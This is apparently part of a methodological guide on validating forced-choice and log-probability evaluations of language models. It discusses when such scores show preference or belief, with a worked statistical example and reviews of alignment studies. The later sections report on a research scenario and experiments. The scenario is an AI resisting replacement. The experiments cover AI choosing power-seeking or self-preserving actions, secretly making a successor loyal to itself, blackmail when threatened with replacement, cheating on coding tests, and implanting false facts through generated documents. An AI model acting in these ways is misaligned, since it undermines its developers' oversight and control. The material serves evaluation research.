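This run shows how much of the result comes from the answer texts. The experimenter must decide what to leave in the prompt. Qian and colleagues use an empty prompt, while Tsvilodub and colleagues keep the general task description and remove only the item's context and question.

A knowledge test fails if accuracy without the question is well above chance. A preference test fails if X wins about as often, and by about as much, without the question as with it. In that case, this set of answers can't separate a general inclination in the model from the familiarity of the wording. The model may still have a preference, since a general inclination can be part of the answer prior.

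### 7. Reword the question and the answers

The experimenter should write several versions of each question and each answer before seeing any results. A simple measure of stability is output consistency, the share of items for which a model gives the same answer under every version. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses output consistency as a reference for a more detailed measure, and applies the detailed measure to 50 open models with five versions of each prompt.

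Evaluators should average results over all versions, because taking the best version inflates the score even for a model that has learned almost nothing. In the Oslo study, models trained on only 2 billion tokens scored on average 3.0 points higher with their best wording than their mean score across wordings.

The check fails if some versions favour X and others favour Y, or if the differences between versions are as large as the claimed preference. The scoring rule, rather than the model, may still be causing this variation. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared 12 prompt versions on seven models and six tests. Results varied much less when a second model judged the written answers than under likelihood scoring or rigid word matching. An experimenter who finds large differences should therefore repeat the comparison with written answers judged this way.

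### 8. Compare several scoring rules

The experimenter chooses the main scoring rule in advance and also reports results under the other rules. Raw-logit scores that failed the second check don't belong in this comparison.

*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) illustrates the risk of picking a scoring rule by custom. On HellaSwag and PIQA, dividing an answer's score by its number of characters often gave better results than dividing by its number of tokens, but some models trained to write answer labels did better with division by tokens. That training also improved the models' written labels much more reliably than it improved their ranking of the full answer texts.

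Two rules will never agree perfectly, because each result contains noise. Abbas and colleagues estimated how much disagreement noise could explain. They measured 64 effects of compression under each rule, split the items into random halves 1,000 times, and correlated the effects found in one half with those in the other. This correlation is the rule's reliability. If two rules measured exactly the same thing, the correlation between them would be limited to about

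$$\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

The reliabilities were 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letters, which limits the correlation between the two methods to 0.77. The observed correlation was 0.10. It rose only to 0.13 when the researchers put every option in every position, so position bias doesn't explain the gap. The sum and the token average of the same cloze scores correlated at 0.60, close to their limit of 0.62.

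The check fails if scoring rules that suit the question favour different answers, or if they disagree by clearly more than noise can explain. The results then support only a conclusion specific to one rule, such as "the model assigns this text a higher total probability".

### 9. Compare with written answers

The tested model should also answer each item, or a random sample of items, in its own words. A person or a second model sorts the replies into X, Y, both, neither and refusal. The experimenter compares the sorted replies with the scores item by item, because mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

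*Recompute or Reuse?* reports both log-probabilities and written replies. The researchers gave 16 models a picture together with the models' own earlier reasoning about a different picture, and asked the same question again. Removing the old evidence from that reasoning raised the new answer's lead in average log-probability by 2.01 nats, compared with removing an equal length of other text. It also raised the share of written replies that matched the new picture by 43.8 points. Both measures moved in the same direction, but the share of replies that matched neither the old nor the new answer rose from 8.35% to 26.50%, and a score that compares only two candidates doesn't measure this increase.

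The check fails if the written replies favour the other answer, or if most of them choose neither. If a base model can't stay on the question, its written replies are weak evidence either way, and the experimenter has to rely on the other checks.

### 10. Compute the uncertainty over items

A test of 200 items with ten answer tokens each has 200 observations, not 2,000. Tokens within an answer depend on one another, as do different versions of the same item. Counting every token as a separate observation would make the standard error about three times too small.

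The experimenter should first average each item's results over orders and wordings to get a single number $d_i$. The standard error of the mean over $n$ independent items is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } d_1, \dots, d_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Items that are variations on one scenario should count as a group. The experimenter can draw whole groups at random many times and see how much the average varies.

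Comparisons between two models or conditions should use the same items and be based on those whose result changed. Suppose 30 of 200 choices change, 22 from Y to X and 8 from X to Y. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 1.6% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Abbas and colleagues use throughout.

For a single test of preference, the check fails if the 95% interval includes no preference (a share of 50% or an average log odds of zero).

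### A worked case with 200 items

A hypothetical test has 200 items, each with one answer expressing attitude X and one expressing attitude Y. Under sequence log-probability, the X answer scores higher on 124 items, or 62%, with a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval of 55% to 69%. Taken alone, this looks like a clear preference for X.

The third check reveals a problem, because X is the shorter answer in three quarters of the items:

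| Items | Number | X wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is shorter | 150 | 106 | 70.7% |
| X is longer | 50 | 18 | 36.0% |
| All | 200 | 124 | 62.0% |

X wins most items when it is shorter and loses most when it is longer. Suppose that the content moves X's share by $a$ in every item, and that length moves it by $b$, upwards when X is shorter and downwards when it is longer. Then

$$0.5 + a + b = 0.707, \qquad 0.5 + a - b = 0.360,$$

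which gives $a = 0.033$ and $b = 0.173$. The effect of length is about five times as large as the effect of content. Giving the two groups equal weight removes $b$ and leaves a share of 53.3% for X. The standard error of this estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.707 \times 0.293}{150} + \frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{50}} = 0.039.$$

The 95% interval therefore extends about 8 points either way, from 46% to 61%. It includes both 50% and 60%, so the test establishes neither indifference nor a preference for X.

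The interval is wider than the first one mainly because only 50 items have a longer X, and they now count for half of the estimate. The correction assumes that length has an equal and opposite effect in the two groups, and that the groups don't differ in other ways, such as subject. A better design would give every item two versions, one with a short X and a long Y and one with the lengths reversed. An experimenter who used separate items instead would need about 760 of them, half in each group, for the interval to exclude 50%, assuming the share stayed at 53.3%.

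## When a score is evidence of a preference or a belief

A result that passes all ten checks doesn't come from an accident of wording, length or order, but the experimenter still has to say what it is evidence of. It is easy to move from a higher score to what a model "prefers" or "believes". Those words can cover four different claims, which the invented question about an AI assistant facing replacement helps to separate:

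| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds this text likelier | "Accepts replacement" has a higher log-probability than "asks people to reconsider it" | The log-probabilities and the formula |
| The model would choose this answer | Asked what the assistant does, the model replies that it accepts | Written replies, other wordings and both orders of the options |
| The model acts on that choice | While working as an assistant, the model learns of its replacement and lets it go ahead | Behaviour in a task that doesn't list the options |
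| The model holds a proposition true | The model treats "my operators are entitled to replace me" as true | Consistent use of the proposition across many questions and tasks, with other explanations ruled out |

A likelier text isn't always the answer the model would choose, because most of its replies may express the losing answer in different words.

Answering a question about a situation also differs from being in it. The question lists the options. An assistant might instead find the notice of its replacement in the middle of a long task, with a goal to finish and tools to use. It would first have to realize that it had a choice.

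Actions are ambiguous evidence of belief. An assistant that lets its operators replace it may believe they are entitled to do so, but it may also be following an instruction to obey, or have missed the notice that it was being replaced. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that true beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two will behave very differently. To infer a belief from behaviour, we therefore have to assume something about the model's aims.

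Showing that a model has a preference takes less evidence than showing that it has a belief. Preferring acceptance largely means choosing it when it is available, so stable choices and matching actions provide most of the evidence needed. A belief has to be about something that can be true or false, and "accepts replacement" is neither. However often a model chooses that answer, the experimenter can't call this a belief without naming a proposition on which the choice depends.

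### Missing answers and described speakers

A forced choice can make a result look stronger than it is because it has no "neither" option. Suppose that when a model writes its own reply about being replaced, the probability is 0.30 for acceptance, 0.10 for a request for reconsideration, and 0.60 for leaving the matter to the operators. A test that lists only the first two gives acceptance 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If the test lists all three and the probabilities stay the same, acceptance falls to 30% and comes second.

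A model may also be predicting what someone else would say. A prompt usually describes a speaker, such as an AI assistant or a patient talking with a counsellor. If $s$ stands for the kind of speaker the model expects, the probability of an answer is an average over speakers:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, s).$$

Suppose that after the words "You are an AI", a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the AI being a cooperative assistant and 0.3 to it being a machine from a science-fiction film. The assistant would accept replacement 90% of the time and the machine 20%, so the probability of acceptance is 0.69. If further training raises the probability of the assistant to 0.95, the probability of acceptance rises to 0.865, although neither character has changed. This weighted average is a way of thinking about the score and doesn't describe how the network works.

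In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 questions in which an AI must choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, meaning one that serves the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. When the system prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it chose that action 99% of the time. The comparison shows, as they intended, that the questions have clear answers. It also shows that one model can give opposite answers to the same questions depending on whose choice it is predicting.

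### Criteria for attributing belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A model can't collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and alter everything inside the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a sentence as true or false and affects what the model then writes.

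Researchers usually search for such a state with a probe, a small separate model that receives the network's internal activations and estimates whether the network treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for calling what a probe finds belief-like:

| Criterion | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Many other properties coincide with truth on settled facts, such as being easy to verify online |
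| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, survives rewording, and extends to combinations such as "A and B" | "Most Westerners believe this" can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | The internal direction that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to output | Nobody has a full account of how models decide, so appropriate use is hard to define |

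All four are matters of degree, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy. On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were detecting a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth itself.

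A forced-choice score is furthest from meeting the use criterion. To test for use, an experimenter changes the representation and checks whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The experimenter then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation as a belief.

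A single forced-choice score can help measure accuracy when there is an answer key. Further prompts can test coherence and uniformity, but only if they ask about the same proposition in different ways. Repeating one question with the options swapped is not enough.

The criteria apply to one moment and don't specify how beliefs should change. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) considers experiments in which a model drops a correct answer after a user objects. The new answer shows a changed belief only if it faithfully reports what the model now believes, and the experiments don't establish this independently. They also don't establish what evidence the model took the objection to provide.

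### When a statement and its denial both score high

Coherence is the easiest of the criteria to test with scores. Suppose an experimenter asks a model whether a statement is true, scores the labels "True" and "False", and gets 0.8 for "True". The experimenter then asks about the statement's denial in a separate prompt and gets 0.6 for "True". Exactly one of the two is true, so degrees of belief in them should add up to 1, but these scores add up to 1.4. Someone who paid $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if its denial is true, would spend $1.40 and always get back $1.

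A forced choice between the statement and its denial would hide the problem. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives 0.57 and 0.43, which look like the beliefs of a model that slightly favours the statement. They add up to 1 because the experimenter divided the original numbers by their total, so the sum is not evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent.

The cause may be a liking for the word "True". In log odds, the scores are 1.39 for the statement and 0.41 for its denial. As in the lettered example, $b$ is the pull of the label and $c$ the pull of the content, here towards the statement:

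$$b + c = 1.39, \qquad b - c = 0.41,$$

which gives $b = 0.90$ and $c = 0.49$. Without the label's pull, the statement would have a probability of 0.62 and its denial 0.38. This repair assumes that the model has one underlying degree of belief and that the label adds a constant to it. The experimenter can test the assumption by rewording both sentences and reversing the labels. If the estimates still vary widely, the 0.62 is an average of inconsistent answers.

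The requirement applies only to numbers that an experimenter presents as degrees of belief. The sequence log-probabilities of a sentence and its denial measure how likely the two texts are, and those probabilities need not add up to 1. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that even the confidence models report in a claim when asked directly does not satisfy basic axioms of probability.

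### The case for inferring belief from behaviour

Other researchers think behaviour is enough to attribute beliefs to a model. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers beliefs from how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, but warns that question answering gives a narrow view and that a model that answers consistently may not be consistent in other settings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the most developed test of this approach. Their results bear directly on the doubt about behaviour, although the paper doesn't reply to Herrmann and Levinstein point by point.

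They propose that a belief should be a single number that predicts many different responses. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds.

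They then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and that the probability of saying yes to decision $j$ depends on it through

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes}_j \mid z)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model says yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its decision depends on the belief. A bet that wins $2 if an event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. With $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 2$, a model takes this bet about half the time when $z$ is one third, 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.6, and 5% of the time when $z$ is 0.1.

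The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for new cases from the model's probability answers alone and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three areas and tested it on the third.

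This is good evidence that a capable model's answers have something in common. It also suggests treating a forced-choice score as one of many possible noisy measurements of $z$. A model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses the bet above may have a stable belief and a poor grasp of odds. Smolin and Wilder found such conflicts much less often in the most capable models.

The results don't show what inside the network produces the pattern, or whose belief it is. A model that consistently played a cautious doctor would also be predictable from one number. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning, then had it continue from that point several times. Its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so some beliefs belong to a particular conversation and not to the model in general. The model was also deciding about described cases, with no consequences for itself. To meet Herrmann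 and Levinstein's standard, the study would need to find an internal state that tracks $z$ and show that changing that state changes the decisions.

### From choosing to acting

Tice and colleagues tested whether writing about AI in a model's training text affects how the model expects an AI to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, adding different documents about AI systems that made up about 1% of the text. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one well-behaved and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

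The test used the lettered format in eight prompt versions, which combined four layouts with both orders of the options. Each prompt for the base models ended with an opening bracket after "Answer:". According to the appendix, in a personality test on the same base models, the choice was the letter with the highest log-probability after such a bracket. The scenario prompts have the same form, so the same rule very likely applied to them.

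The scenarios come from two sources, and the fall from 45% to 9% concerns the 2,671 based on articles, podcasts and similar material. The other 1,503 come from a textbook. These are the shares of misaligned choices, in percent:

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Instruction-tuned model, articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
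| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The last column is for models with a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each article scenario, showing an AI in a similar position taking the well-behaved action and explaining why it rejected the alternative. A lower score on those scenarios could therefore reflect familiarity with the right answer. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios is better evidence of a general change, because the researchers generated no documents for them.

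For the base models, the result supports the claim that, after a prompt describing an AI, the letter of the well-behaved action becomes more probable. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. The third row of the table is a reason not to infer more than this. Training on documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's share of misaligned choices, but after instruction tuning that model made fewer such choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. The reported standard errors are calculated across the eight prompt versions, so they show sensitivity to layout but not how much results vary between scenarios.

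OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether such training changes what a model does. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but gave them no safety training. The models reasoned before answering in every test.

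On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller and all three mostly chose the well-behaved action. The effect did not carry over to the other tests. In chat, the model trained on well-behaved AI and the one trained on misaligned AI scored about the same on five of seven tests. The first did better on a test of whether a model threatened with replacement would use blackmail, and the second did better on one about concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tasks where the models could act, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

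OpenAI's experiment doesn't refute the earlier one, because it used a different model and added the documents only late in training, and the researchers acknowledge that more documents might have had a larger effect. But within this experiment, models that differed in their choices did not differ consistently in their actions. An experimenter who had only the scenario scores would have wrongly predicted a difference in behaviour. Even if the behaviour had differed, to claim that the models hold a belief, the experimenter would need to state the proposition, such as "AI systems should defer to their developers", and show that the models use it when reasoning about cases unlike those in the documents.

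### Beliefs about the self

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) makes a more direct claim about belief. It starts from Beck's cognitive model in clinical psychology, which holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, all written from one of six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

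The test of what the models had learned used 96 items, each a situation with six replies, one for each belief. The models wrote nothing, and the reply with the highest length-normalised log-likelihood counted as the model's choice. The six replies were similar in length, which limits the effect of the normalisation. The main results cover 60 items about matters the training reactions didn't address, such as how a person copes or explains an event. On these items, the share of choices that matched the trained belief started at 16.7% (one in six), averaged over the six beliefs, and rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

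The controls rule out several simple explanations. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce the shift, and neither a general move towards negative or positive replies nor similarity to the training text accounted for all of it. Two other results make it harder to call the shift a belief about the self:

- Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something." In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell from 23.3 to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The training had mostly made certain replies likelier whatever the situation. As with any correction for the answer prior, the subtraction can't tell a general outlook from a liking for those sentences.
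- Models also changed their judgements about two other people, Sam and Jordan, by about as much as their judgements about themselves, although Jordan never appeared in the training text. A belief that "I am incapable" should not make Jordan incapable as well.

The training did affect other tests. Wu and colleagues gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Models trained to see themselves as incapable gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both answered correctly without that option. Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect, and it appeared in all five sets of models. They also correctly predicted that models trained on worthlessness would be less likely to state a need of their own. Several other measures changed with any negative belief, and conformity didn't change.

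Wu and colleagues call these tests behavioural, but they also scored fixed answers by likelihood. The effect extends to different questions, which a shallow change in wording would not easily explain. The results don't show that a model writing freely would withhold an answer it could otherwise give. Showing that would require written answers to the same questions without an "I don't know" option. A claim of belief would also require testing how the models respond to contrary evidence, which Wu and colleagues list as untested. They use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that matches the theory's predictions.

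### Stated and inferred reasons

A model's explanation of its choice may also seem to reveal the belief behind it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tests whether such explanations are connected to the structure of the model's behaviour. Its benchmark has 500 basic problems, each a choice between two profiles described by four attributes. Every problem appears in five themes, with four prompt versions of each, for a total of 10,000 prompts.

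Comparing many choices of this kind can show which attributes affect a model's choices. Suppose a model recommends job candidates and always gives experience as its reason. If swapping the candidates' experience changes 5% of its recommendations and swapping their salary demands changes 60%, the stated reason doesn't describe how it chooses. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same worry that models conducting job interviews might rely on race or gender while giving acceptable reasons.

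A match between stated and inferred reasons would still not be enough to show a belief. A model might favour experience out of habit, without representing it as a sign of a good employee. To test this, the experimenter could tell the model that experience makes no difference in this job and repeat the choices. If the model's recommendations depend on experience as much as before, a belief in its usefulness doesn't explain the influence of experience.

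### How deeply models hold an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing belief because they know exactly which proposition is at issue. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one false fact at a time, from a set of 24 that ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three ways of doing this: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the network's weights, and further training on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

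They tested each fact in three ways. To test generality, they set tasks that involve the fact without mentioning it. For example, if the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model to question what it had learned, or had another model argue against it over four turns. Another model judged whether the written replies fitted the false fact or the true one. Finally, they used probes to compare the implanted fact's internal representation with those of true statements.

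Models given the fact in a system prompt used it in their code and estimates but often gave it up when challenged, and the probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge. Direct edits mostly failed even to make models use the fact in other tasks. Training on documents worked best. Models trained this way applied the fact in distant contexts and defended it in debate, and its representation often resembled that of real knowledge. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

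These tests cover much of what Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, including use in new tasks and evidence from inside the network. However, the comparison of representations shows a resemblance but doesn't establish that the model relies on the representation. Researchers could test this by changing the representation and observing the replies. The judging also partly resembles a forced choice, because the researchers left out replies that didn't clearly fit either version. The untrained model refused half of the open-ended questions about recent events and the trained model refused a fifth, so the percentages for that topic describe only the replies that gave an answer.

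Even the best method produced beliefs that depended on the question. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A forced-choice test that used only one of these prompts would have recorded either a firm belief in the law or none.
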